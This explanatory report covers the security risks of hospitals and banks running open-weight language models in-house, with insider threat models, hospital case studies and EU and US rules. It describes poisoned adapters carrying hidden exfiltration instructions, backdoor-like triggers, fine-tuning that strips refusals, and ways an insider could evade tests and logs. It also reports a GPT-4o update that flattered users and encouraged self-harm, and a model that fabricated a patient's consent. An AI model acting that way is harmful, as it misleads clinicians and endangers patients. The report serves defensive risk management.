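# Safety risks when organizations run open-weight AI models in-house

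## What changes when an organization runs the model itself

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Customers usually rent access to a model that stays on the computers of the company that trained it, and they send it requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma or OpenAI's gpt-oss, instead publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Hospitals, banks and other firms now download such models and run them on machines they control, often so that patient records or client files never leave the building. This is usually called in-house or on-premise deployment.

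Running the model in-house also changes who controls it. A hosted provider decides which version customers get, filters inputs and outputs, looks for abuse and can close an account. When an organization runs the model itself, insiders (employees, contractors and anyone else with authorized access) have to do this work, or nobody does. In a hospital, for example, an engineer can retrain the model one afternoon and every doctor will be using the new version the next day. Most of the harm insiders do will be accidental, but some may be deliberate and needs different defences, because someone intent on harm can ignore a warning that would stop a hurried engineer from making a mistake.

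### Where the parts sit

A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training, stored on disk as ordinary files. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two open models has 116.8 billion parameters, takes up 60.8 GiB (about 65 GB), and fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor (GPU), while the smaller runs on systems with 16 GB of memory. Anyone who can overwrite an organization's weight files can replace its model with another.

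Running the model requires an inference server, which is software that loads the model's files into GPU memory, runs requests through the weights and sends back text. One example is vLLM, an open-source program. Staff usually reach the server through a chat page in a browser, such as the one Open WebUI provides, which checks their login, stores their conversations and passes each message on. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes this setup at University Hospital Bonn, where requests pass through a proxy that admits traffic only from the hospital's network, then Open WebUI, then vLLM. All three run on one server, along with monitoring software.

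A system prompt is a plain-text instruction, stored in the chat page's settings, that the operator places before every user's message, for example an order to answer in German and to name a source for every drug dose. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system instructions above a user's when the two conflict, but training doesn't guarantee that the model will follow that ranking. Chat software can also bypass the ranking by letting users change the system prompt itself. Open WebUI keeps separate system prompts for a model, a user and a single conversation. According to SUSE's manual *Configuring Open WebUI for AI Interaction*, ordinary users may set the conversation's prompt, which overrides the other two.

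Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples, which changes its weights. It needs little equipment. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small open-weight model to pick out findings in radiology reports. The tuned model matched a leading hosted model on that task, and every training set-up fitted on a 24 GB consumer GPU.

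Engineers often leave the model's original files unchanged and train an adapter, a small separate file of weights that the server adds to the original weights when the model runs. For a weight matrix *W*, a common type of adapter called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) stores two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and the server uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it holds 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, less than one per cent as many. A file of a few dozen megabytes can therefore change how a 65-gigabyte model behaves.

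Steering leaves even less of a trace, because it changes a model's behaviour without changing its stored weights. While the model runs, each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations *h*, to the next. Code in the serving software can add a multiple α of a chosen direction *v*, so that the next layer receives *h* + α*v*. The effect disappears if the server restarts without that code.

### Why organizations choose it

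Hospitals put privacy first. In many countries, according to Nowak and colleagues, they do not permit staff to use external language-model services with clinical data. An approved local tool also gives staff an alternative to unapproved ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a spring 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. That figure includes organizations that only suspected such use, but a hospital cannot safely assume that its doctors avoid AI tools just because it does not provide any.

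The cost argument is harder to judge. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) estimates costs for a mid-sized hospital that sends 15 requests a second for twelve hours a day, or 648,000 requests daily. At the prices of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that traffic would cost $900,000 a year, compared with a one-time cost of $150,000 for a server with four GPUs. The server figure covers hardware but not salaries, and the assumed traffic is very high. In the Bonn trial, 22 radiologists sent 40 requests in their busiest hour; at that rate, it would take nearly 30,000 people to send 15 requests a second. Automated processing of records might reach that volume, but doctors typing questions probably would not.

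Part of the saving comes from choosing an open-weight model, regardless of where it runs. In June 2026, open-weight models handled 29% of the text passing through Vercel's gateway, which routes requests to many models, but accounted for less than 4% of the spending, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. A firm that only wants a cheap model can pay a provider to run an open-weight one.

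Control is the benefit of running a model locally that is hardest to get from a rented one. No vendor can silently update or retire a local model, so the hospital keeps the version it tested, and no government can switch it off remotely. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, cite the export controls that the United States temporarily placed on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as an example of how access to a rented model can end suddenly.

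### What the organization gives up

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it told companies that in some settings they would have to add safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. A hosted service, for example, uses filters, which are separate programs that inspect requests and answers and block harmful ones. A developer can publish such filters with the open weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who runs the model can disable them. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but this behavior is stored in the weights, and a little retraining can remove it.

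An organization that runs the model itself also loses the developer's misuse monitoring. By default, OpenAI logs what customers send and receive through its programming interface and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps the same material for at least 30 days for its strongest models, under the policy in its *Covered Models*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company does this because sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and a filter that examines each request separately will miss the pattern. A hospital with its own server can also keep logs, but it sees only its own traffic and has to build and staff the detection itself.

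Until recently, monitoring meant that the provider held the customer's text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews automated checks that look for patterns across requests while the text stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive only a signal about the type of activity. Anthropic announced a similar scheme in September 2026 after talks with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. These schemes weaken the privacy case for running a model in-house, but they don't help an organization whose rules forbid sending the data out, because the prompt still has to reach the provider's model.

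A provider can also enforce its rules. Anthropic applies its usage policy, real-time filters and enforcement to all traffic, including traffic from customers whose text it does not retain. On a local server, only the organization can lock out a user, and no one can cut off the organization's own access. OpenAI states that it cannot revoke access to gpt-oss. Enforcement has gaps in hosted arrangements too. Customers who obtain an exemption from OpenAI's logging take on responsibility for their users' conduct, which makes their position somewhat like that of a hospital with its own server.

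Finally, an organization that controls its own copy of a model loses the developer's ability to update it. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which no one could withdraw. Zingg and colleagues add that no established channel exists for sending fixes to local models. An organization may never hear that a fix exists, and the fix may not work if the organization has fine-tuned its copy.

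### Who can read and change what

A hypothetical hospital runs gpt-oss-120b on one server, using vLLM to serve the model and Open WebUI as the chat page. One system prompt applies to the whole hospital, and the radiology department has trained its own adapter.

| Role | Can read | Can change | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user (doctor, nurse, clerk) | Own conversations; documents that colleagues share | Own messages; the system prompt of the current conversation, if the hospital allows it; own chat history, by deleting it | A colleague who receives the output; a reviewer of the logs, if a copy survives deletion |
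| Prompt administrator (holds the admin role in the chat page) | All settings; staff conversations, unless the hospital switches this off | The system prompt for everyone, the choice of models and tools, other people's permissions | Users who spot odd answers; a second administrator, if the hospital keeps old versions of the prompt |
| Machine-learning engineer | Weights, adapters, test results and training examples, which may contain patient records | Weights and adapters, and so the model's behaviour for everyone who uses them | A colleague who repeats the safety tests or compares the files with approved copies |
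| System administrator | Everything on the server, including logs and live requests | Everything on the server: files, serving software, network rules, logs | Someone who keeps records on a separate machine |
| Outside supplier of a model or adapter | Nothing, as long as the server cannot reach the internet | The files, before the hospital downloads them | Someone who compares the download with the original, provided the original is sound |

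The last column is the weakest because nearly every entry depends on a second person doing something the software does not require. In a small team, the engineer who trains the adapter may well be the only person who tests it.

Customers of hosted services also have ordinary users and prompt administrators, with much the same powers. Running the model in-house adds the powers of the engineer and the system administrator. To change the model, a hosted customer can at most send training examples through the provider's interface. It has no direct access to the stored weights or the software that runs them.

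Open WebUI's *Permissions* explains that a user keeps any right granted by one of their groups, even if they also belong to a stricter group. An administrator who adds a nurse to a "power users" group for image generation may therefore also give them the right to edit system prompts. According to Open WebUI's *Roles*, the admin role bypasses most permission checks by default, although a setting can stop administrators from reading other people's chats.

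The inference server is a larger security weakness. vLLM's *Security* lists functions that the server's access key does not protect, including one that updates the model's weights and another that runs prompts. If a ward computer can reach vLLM directly, someone using it can therefore do more than a nurse can through the chat page, because direct requests bypass that page, the hospital's system prompt and the stored conversation. vLLM's developers recommend a proxy that allows a short list of functions and blocks the rest. Loading a new adapter on a running server is off by default, and they advise restricting it to trusted administrators.

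### Two kinds of victim, four threat models

Misuse of the model harms outsiders, such as the victim of a fraudulent letter or malicious code that a staff member wrote with the hospital's model. Other failures harm the people who rely on the model, including the doctor who reads a false drug interaction, the patient who takes the drug, and anyone whose record leaks. Zingg and colleagues note that people who use a model to hurt others have no motive to install a fix, whereas a security flaw in ordinary software usually hurts whoever runs the program and so gives them one.

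Because the model's weights are public, an employee who wants a version without refusals can download one at home. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. For that employee, the hospital's installation adds a bigger server, patient data and perhaps a connection to other hospital systems. By contrast, harm to those who rely on the model can happen only through the installed copy, since that is the one the doctors consult. A hospital with a small security budget has good reason to address that harm first.

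The careless insider means no harm and is trying to get work done. People in any role can be careless, but their mistakes can be more serious if they have write access, which is permission to change weights, adapters, instructions or serving software. For example, an engineer might fine-tune the model on harmless reports and weaken its refusals without noticing, or a system administrator might open a network port for a test and forget to close it. The likely victims are the hospital's own staff and patients. Because careless people do not hide their tracks, required tests, a second reviewer and a plain log have a fair chance of catching their mistakes.

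A malicious insider knows about those checks and may run some of them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), which concerns employees of AI companies, lists personal grievance, ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign state among the motives. It also reports that leading AI developers admit they cannot yet stop the most sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service, and a hospital should not expect to do better. The access an insider needs depends on the aim. Getting the model's help with a crime against a third party takes only an ordinary account and some skill with prompts. To make the model give doctors wrong answers, which would harm patients, an insider needs the rights of a prompt administrator, an engineer or a system administrator.

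An outsider who uses an insider's account has the same access as its owner. A doctor's password gives the intruder free use of the model and access to the doctor's past conversations, which may contain many patient details, while a system administrator's password gives access to everything. The intruder probably usually wants data, in which case the victims are patients, or computing power, in which case they are strangers. Behaviour that does not fit the account, such as requests for exploit code from a surgeon's account at four in the morning, gives the intruder away. Anthropic reports thefts of its business customers' credentials and says they are hard to detect without the ability to monitor traffic. A hospital that runs its own model has no provider to do that monitoring, and checking the weight files would not help, because an intruder with a doctor's password does not change them.

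Someone who supplies an altered model can attack a hospital without having an account on its systems. They only need a place in the chain of downloads, which tends to be long for open-weight models because one group trains the model, others compress or fine-tune it, and still others repost the result. The aim may be theft or sabotage, and the victims are the hospital and its patients. Red Hat (2026), which sells software for containing such attacks, reproduced one in which a 35 MB adapter carried a hidden instruction to copy confidential drug research to an outside address while giving normal replies. Cutting the server off from the internet would stop that theft, but it wouldn't stop an adapter that gives a wrong dose whenever a certain drug comes up, because the false answer only has to reach the doctor's screen. The engineer who installs such a file is a careless insider at worst, and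 may have followed all the hospital's rules.

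## Two hospitals that run their own models, and the rules they work under

The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, runs a larger version of the hypothetical hospital's system. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that staff open from inside Epic, the hospital's electronic record system. The assistant uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B, served with vLLM, and a simplified version of Open WebUI as its chat page. After a one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians, the hospital opened the assistant to doctors, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations, mostly to find information, summarize records or draft notes. Users asked for help with a clinical decision in about one conversation in nine.

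In Germany, University Medicine Magdeburg gives its staff a general chat tool with no link to the record system, while radiation oncologists at University Hospital Erlangen have fine-tuned a model on their own letters.

### Who built the systems and who can use them

Saint-Luc's own team built the assistant. It runs on a $400,000 server with eight GPUs, which the hospital also uses for research and automated medical coding. When a doctor opens the assistant, Epic issues a temporary token that limits the software to what that doctor may already see about the patient on the screen. The software puts the patient's allergies, conditions and medication ahead of the question, then adds as many as 20 documents from the record, stopping at 50,000 characters. It can also fetch recent letters from a network that care providers in Brussels share. Each answer comes with a list of its source documents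 so the doctor can check it.

All this controls who can read which record. The token can't stop an engineer from replacing the model's files, because doing that doesn't go through Epic.

Magdeburg's system is simpler. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hospital's Data Integration Center developed the platform and launched it in March 2025. By the time of the survey that spring, 322 of the hospital's 5,511 employees had registered, more than a third of them administrative staff. Researchers can also send patient data to the model in bulk through a programming interface.

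The model is Llama 3.2 Vision, which has 90 billion parameters and reads images as well as text. It runs on a single H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights would need about 180 GB, so the center must have used a compressed copy or kept part of the model in the server's ordinary memory. Grünig and colleagues do not say which. A compressed copy would matter for security because it is a new set of files that someone other than Meta may have made.

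They also estimate that the system costs about €150 per million tokens (word fragments), roughly ten times the price of a hosted service. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed*, by contrast, projected savings for a busy hospital. The estimate is based on an output of 25 tokens a second, and a server that answered many people at once would cost less per token, but Magdeburg's team considers control over its data worth the extra cost.

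In *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, Hou, Bert and colleagues (2025) describe how the Erlangen oncologists trained an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 so that it could draft letters about patients' diagnoses and treatment. They used 14,479 of the department's letters from 2010 to 2023 and left in the names of patients and physicians. Training took 58 hours on hospital hardware. When the paper was published, the model was not yet in routine use, and the team was planning a clinical trial through a page on the hospital's internal network. The adapter already needed protection, because the team could not rule out that someone with a copy might extract private details from it. The hospital may therefore have to treat the adapter file as a patient record.

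### How a change reaches the doctors

Griot and colleagues describe how Saint-Luc releases new model versions. Before updating or fine-tuning a model, the team evaluates it on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, and on the hospital's own standard tasks. The hospital's "champions", physicians from several specialties who helped to develop the assistant, then use the new version in real clinical work. The length of this trial depends on the size of the change, and the champions' feedback determines whether everyone else gets the new version. The hospital also records which model version produced each response.

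This procedure should work well against honest mistakes. It delays the release, has people who did not build the model review it, and identifies the version responsible when something goes wrong. Its weak part is MedQA, which tests exam knowledge. A model could do well on it and still give bad advice about one drug, or answer requests it should refuse. A malicious engineer could more easily bypass the procedure, because it starts only when someone announces a change. None of the checks in the published description would detect that an engineer had overwritten the files after they were approved.

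In the small Erlangen evaluation, five physicians rated letters for ten patients on a four-point scale. The average was 3.4 for practical benefit and 2.9 for correctness, where 3 meant minor inaccuracies that were irrelevant to the case. The worst letter concerned a woman with rectal cancer who had turned down brachytherapy, a treatment that places radiation sources inside the body. The model wrote that she had agreed to it, and it listed appointments and described a gynaecological examination that had not taken place. Hou and colleagues insist that a physician review every letter, and they think this could take a minute or less in most cases. A doctor who had spoken to the patient would probably spot a false record of consent in that time, but a colleague signing letters at the end of a shift might miss it.

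The researchers also found that changing one phrase in the input could reverse the content of a letter. The model wrote that the patient needed time to think if the input contained "recommended treatment", but that the patient had agreed if it contained "planned treatment". The effect was mostly specific to letters by one physician, whose writing habits the model had learned from the training data. It resembles a backdoor because it depends on a particular phrase and a particular name, although nobody planted it. Ten test letters would expose it only if they happened to include both. Hou and colleagues found it by varying the input systematically, which works less well when someone has deliberately chosen an obscure trigger.

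Magdeburg's published evaluation is a survey completed by 91 users. About 60% rated the quality of the answers as moderately or extremely satisfactory, and 40 respondents estimated that they saved at least half an hour a week. Twelve complained about false answers, such as invented references. Grünig and colleagues acknowledge that enthusiasts were probably more likely to respond, and the hospital offered free data storage to the three units that returned the most questionnaires. The survey is useful evidence that people like the tool, but it can't establish how often the model is wrong, because users don't know about the errors they missed.

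Lausanne University Hospital tested models more thoroughly before deploying any. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, gave six open-weight models seven tasks, mostly built from the hospital's own French documents. In the easiest, the researchers hid two made-up sentences about a purple dinosaur in discharge letters, and the best model found them almost every time. The models did badly at finding names, addresses and other identifying details. The best of them scored 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms, compared with 0.94 for an older type of model trained for that job. A hospital that relied on one of the six to remove names from letters before fine-tuning would leave many names in.

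The Lausanne results also show that a downloaded fine-tuned model can do worse than the general model it was built from. Phi4, a general model, came first at translating discharge letters into English. Meditron3-Phi4, a version of it with extra medical training, came last, and clinicians found invented content in 55% of its translations. An engineer choosing between the two by name would probably have picked Meditron3-Phi4.

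It is hard to know how many hospitals run tests like these. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that, in a 2023 survey, 61% of American hospitals using predictive models had checked accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test. These figures mainly concern software that estimates risks, such as a patient's chance of deteriorating, so the rate for language models could be quite different. They could also include hospitals that ran a local test once and never repeated it.

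The accounts of Saint-Luc, Magdeburg and Erlangen don't specify who can overwrite the weights or the system prompt, or whether one person can do it alone. They also don't describe checking the running files against approved copies or testing whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The Magdeburg and Erlangen papers don't describe an approval process for changes or routine monitoring of answers either. The hospitals may well have some of these controls. The papers are about adoption, user opinion and the quality of letters, and a security team may prefer not to publish its arrangements.

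### Watching the answers

At Saint-Luc, clinicians can rate each answer, choose a reason and add a comment. The project team triages reported incidents as they arrive and reviews them in monthly meetings. During the pilot, physicians rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. After the hospital-wide launch, the share of answers rated fell below 1%, with 190 ratings in five months.

That is too few to detect a subtle change in the model. Users sent 20,225 messages in those five months. If an altered model had given a dangerous answer to one message in 200, about 100 dangerous answers would have reached staff, and at the overall rate, about one would have received a rating of any kind. Doctors surely rate an answer more often when they notice that it is wrong, but the errors they miss are the most likely to hurt someone.

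The ratings are also hard to interpret. One physician rated an answer positively but complained in the comment that it had left out the measurements of an eye operation. A dashboard that counts only ratings would record that answer as a success. The pilot did uncover a technical fault, though. Physicians noticed missing pathology results, and the team traced one omission to documents that the record system had not indexed correctly.

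Griot and colleagues also doubt, given the low numbers, that user ratings can support continuous supervision. They suggest reading a random sample of conversations or using a second model to flag unsafe answers. Either would reduce patients' privacy. When the researchers studied how people used the assistant in the pilot, they classified only the first message and title of each conversation and did not read the answers, to protect patients' anonymity.

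### The European rule for devices a hospital makes itself

European law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. Griot and colleagues place their assistant in class IIa, the second-lowest of four main risk classes. A company selling such software would need approval from a notified body, an independent organization that assesses devices before they are sold. Article 5(5) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation removes this step for devices that a health institution makes and uses only internally. Saint-Luc notified Belgium's medicines agency that its assistant was an in-house device. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, confirms that a notified body would not assess such a device, though a hospital may choose to have its quality system certified.

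The same software would therefore get an outside assessment only if Saint-Luc bought it rather than built it. In exchange, the hospital takes on duties, which the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a body of representatives from EU member states, explains in its non-binding *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023). The hospital needs a quality management system and has to manage risks throughout the device's life. It must document the design, the manufacturing process and the performance data, review experience from clinical use and correct faults. It must also publish a declaration that identifies the device and either confirms that it meets the regulation's safety requirements or explains which ones it does not meet. National authorities can ask for details of modifications, incidents and complaints.

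"Manufacturing" includes making a device out of another type of product, so a hospital that sets up a general open-weight model to support diagnoses is probably a manufacturer even if it never changes the weights.

Some hospitals may struggle to qualify because they have to show that no equivalent device on the market meets their patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance. MDCG expects technical, biological or clinical reasons, and excludes devices that a hospital makes purely to save money. Wanting to keep data in the building may not be enough on its own. If a suitable commercial product appears later, the hospital should start moving to it.

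The device also has to stay within one legal entity. If the Erlangen department treated its letter-writing model as an in-house device, it could not pass the adapter to a separate hospital under this exemption. As a useful side effect, this restriction discourages hospitals from circulating files that may contain patient details.

MDCG advises hospitals to evaluate and document "critical" changes. The hospital decides which changes are critical, and the guidance does not specify that a second person must approve them. An engineer who has weakened the model's refusals without noticing might reasonably think the change too small to count. The regulation calls for protection against unauthorized access, but an engineer with write access is authorized. Good documentation would help an investigator reconstruct what a malicious engineer did, as long as someone else kept the documents.

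It is less clear whether the rule covers a general chat tool like Magdeburg's. Health care staff there reported using it for decision support. Grünig and colleagues list this among the complex tasks the tool helped with, but do not discuss its status under device law. For approved devices, MDCG says Article 5(5) applies when an institution decides to change a product's intended purpose, but not when a professional uses the product outside that purpose. By analogy, a writing tool would not necessarily become a medical device because one doctor asked it for a diagnosis, but a hospital that recommended it for diagnoses would find it harder to argue that it isn't one.

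### When a hospital becomes a provider under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on the "provider" of an AI system, roughly the organization that develops it and puts it into use under its own name. An organization that only uses a system is a "deployer" and has fewer duties. MDCG (2025), a set of answers written with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board, treats the manufacturer of a medical device as the provider. A hospital that makes its own medical assistant is therefore a provider, whether or not it fine-tunes the model.

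The EU AI Act's requirements depend mostly on whether a system is "high-risk". For medical devices, the main test is whether a notified body has to assess them. In-house devices that meet the conditions of Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation need no such assessment, so they fall outside the category. The law firm King & Spalding's *Navigating the Interplay Between EU AI Act and Medical Device Regulations* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and adds that other duties, such as disclosure, might still apply. An in-house device can still be high-risk if it has a use that the Act separately lists as high-risk, such as the triage of emergency patients.

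Saint-Luc's assistant would thus be high-risk if a company sold it, but is probably not high-risk as an in-house system. Griot and colleagues report that they followed many of the high-risk requirements anyway, including technical documentation, version control and user training. A hospital with less time or money could decide not to. MDCG and the Artificial Intelligence Board have promised further guidance on in-house medical AI because of its inherent risks.

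Fine-tuning matters more when a hospital starts from someone else's product. A hospital that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it becomes the provider of the modified system and takes over the provider's duties. A substantial modification is, broadly, a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The modified system needs a new assessment even if the hospital never supplies it to anyone else. Changes that the manufacturer specified in advance and the original assessment covered do not count as substantial modifications.

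The Act also has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as Meta and Alibaba. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, an organization that modifies one of these models becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Hospitals fall far below this threshold. Meta spent 1.3 million GPU-hours training the model that Hou and colleagues used. Their fine-tuning took 58 hours on at most two less powerful GPUs. That is at most 116 GPU-hours, less than one ten-thousandth of Meta's total. However, the threshold measures computing power, and even a tiny amount of training can change what a model tells doctors.

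The high-risk duties are not yet in force. Those for AI in medical devices were due to start in August 2027, but an amendment postponed the high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists separately and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

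### The position in the United States

American law has no close counterpart to Article 5(5). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional's decision, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The source list at Saint-Luc would help meet the last condition, although it doesn't explain how the model reached its answer. A tool like Magdeburg's would fail the condition on images if a hospital intended it to read scans.

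Federal rules also exempt licensed practitioners from registering devices that they make or alter solely for use in their own practice. It is unclear how far this exemption applies to a hospital that runs one model for a thousand employees.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals across the United States, issued voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI. It asks hospitals to set up formal governance, assess AI tools for risk and bias, monitor the tools' quality in use, and report safety incidents confidentially.

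### Which checks would stop someone with write access

Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Monash University in Australia give more specific advice in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*. They propose checks for every stage of a hospital model's life and name who should carry out each one. They describe the framework as conceptual and say it still needs validation in real hospitals.

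Before release, a model has to pass two gates. At the first, developers document where the training data came from and how they selected it, and the hospital's IT security team verifies this. At the second, the security team checks the model's origin and tests it for backdoors, while a clinical governance committee oversees tests of its performance and reasoning. If a model fails, staff should escalate the case instead of just discarding the file, because a failure this late may indicate a sophisticated attack. A model that passes is first used for a narrow, clearly defined task.

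Once the model is in use, each request goes through several checks. The system confirms the user's identity and limits how many requests they can send, then screens the text for hidden instructions. If the model tries to use a tool, such as a function that edits a record, separate software checks that the action is allowed. A clinician or administrator has to approve anything with serious consequences, such as a referral. A final filter checks the model's response for harmful content and sensitive information before the user sees it. Staff also keep logs, review safety incidents and repeat the adversarial tests from time to time.

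Goh and colleagues mainly consider outside attackers, poisoned downloads and misbehaving users. The table applies their checks to an engineer who is allowed to change the model.

| Check | Who carries it out | If the engineer is careless | If the engineer is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the model's origin and every modification | Developers; IT security verifies data records | Helps colleagues trace a bad file | The engineer can leave the change out |
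| Test for backdoors before release | IT security | May catch a poisoned download | Misses an unfamiliar trigger, or files swapped after the test |
| Test reasoning, bias and unsafe medical requests | Clinical governance committee | Good chance of finding lost accuracy or refusals, if repeated after each change | Misses a narrow change, or files swapped after the test |
| Confirm identity and limit requests | IT security | No effect | No effect, because the engineer has a valid login |
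| Screen inputs and filter outputs | Developers | Blocks some harmful text | The engineer may control the filter, and a wrong dose looks much like a right one |
| Restrict the model's tools and data | Developers and clinical governance | Limits the damage | Limits the damage if someone else controls the permissions |
| Require approval for serious actions | Clinicians | Stops errors that the clinician recognizes | Stops the same errors, unless the engineer can bypass the approval step |
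| Keep logs, review incidents and repeat tests | IT security and clinical governance | Likely to find a lasting fault | May expose the engineer, unless they can edit the logs or restore the old files first |

Most of these checks would help catch a careless engineer's mistakes if staff repeat the tests after every change, but none reliably stops a malicious engineer from altering the model. Staff test for tampering mainly before release, and an engineer with write access can change the model at any time afterwards. Clinician approval is the most robust of the later checks because it depends on someone outside the technical team, but it covers only actions the model tries to take. If a doctor changes a prescription because the model displayed a false drug interaction, the model has taken no action that needs approval.

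The framework also applies the principle of least privilege to the model's tools, giving each only the permissions it needs. The checklist does not extend the principle to the people who maintain the model. Goh and colleagues recommend access controls, secure storage and audit logs for model weights, but to prevent theft. Preventing unwanted changes requires a different rule, because many people may need to read the weights and very few need to overwrite them.

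The checklist's division of labour could help, but only if the engineer who trains a model does not also test it. Separating the two jobs would not require new technology. The hospital could give the right to release a model to someone who cannot train one, and have the clinical committee test the copy doctors are using, without warning the engineer in advance. A system administrator could still defeat these tests by sending the committee's questions to a clean copy, so someone else would need to verify which files the server had loaded.

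## How banks and other firms govern the models they run

Large banks have long separated the people who build the statistical models that set credit limits or estimate losses from the people who approve them. They call this practice model risk management. It is more formal than anything in the published accounts of the hospital systems, and a bank could apply much of it to a language model on its own server. But when American regulators rewrote their guidance on the practice in April 2026, they left out generative AI.

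### Inventory, validation, monitoring and change control

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from using models. A model can cause a loss because it is wrong, or because a bank built it for one purpose and uses it for another.

The first step is an inventory of every model the bank is using or developing, with enough detail to judge the risks. Without one, the bank can't know which models still need checking.

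Validation tests whether a model works as expected, usually before the bank first uses it. Validators examine the model's design, including its assumptions and the choice of data. They also compare the model's output with what later happened, which is called outcomes analysis. If a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank should see about 200 defaults. If it sees 400, either the model is wrong or the economy has changed, and the bank needs to find out which. Through monitoring, the bank repeats these comparisons for as long as it uses the model.

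The guidance also describes "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the right expertise, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get a model changed. Influence matters because a junior validator who finds a fault in a profitable model may struggle to stop its release.

Change control governs who may alter a model and how. In their 2011 guidance, which the new text replaces, the regulators said that only approved people should be able to alter a model's code, and that the bank should log every change so that auditors could check it. That sentence dealt most directly with the risk of an insider who has write access. The new guidance has no equivalent in its sections on monitoring and controls, although it says that the timing of validation depends partly on how often and how much a model changes. The regulators probably did not mean that code no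 longer needs protection, since they were writing a shorter and more flexible document.

### A fine-tuned model that drafts loan memos

Suppose a bank fine-tunes an open-weight model to draft memos about small businesses that want to borrow. An engineer trains an adapter on old memos, and a loan officer reads each new draft before deciding whether to lend.

The bank would first have to decide what to enter in its inventory. The memos depend on the adapter, the system prompt, and the serving software and its settings as well as the downloaded model, so the model's name alone is not enough. If the inventory lists only the model, the engineer can replace the adapter and the entry will still look correct.

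A language model is harder to validate than a credit model. A validator can check whether each variable in a simple statistical formula makes sense, but nobody can review billions of weights that way. For models like this, the guidance suggests other methods, such as benchmarking against another model. The bank could give the same loan files to the original model and the fine-tuned one and have experienced lenders grade both sets of memos. The validator should also run each file several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same request.

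Open weights make some of this validation easier. The validator can run as many tests as the hardware allows, and the model will not change between the test and the launch unless someone at the bank changes it. But developers of open-weight models often do not publish their training data, so the validator cannot check how they chose it. The guidance describes the same difficulty with products that banks buy from vendors. A bank can question a vendor during contract talks, but downloading a model usually involves no such talks.

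Monitoring is more likely to catch a widespread fault than a narrow one. If a careless update spoils 5% of a bank's loan memos, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one bad memo. Suppose instead that a borrower bribes an engineer to make the model leave out missed payments, but only in memos about that borrower's company. If the bank produces 5,000 memos a year and ten concern that company, a random sample of 100 has only about an 18% chance of including any of the ten. A reviewer who did read one of them would still have to compare it with the loan file to notice the omission.

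Change control could stop a bribed engineer, provided the bank enforces it with technical permissions as well as a written rule.

### What the April guidance leaves out

Three federal agencies, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the revised guidance on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve published it as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The guidance describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore excludes both. (Agentic AI systems take actions, such as sending a payment, as well as producing text.) The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a model that estimates the chance of fraud.

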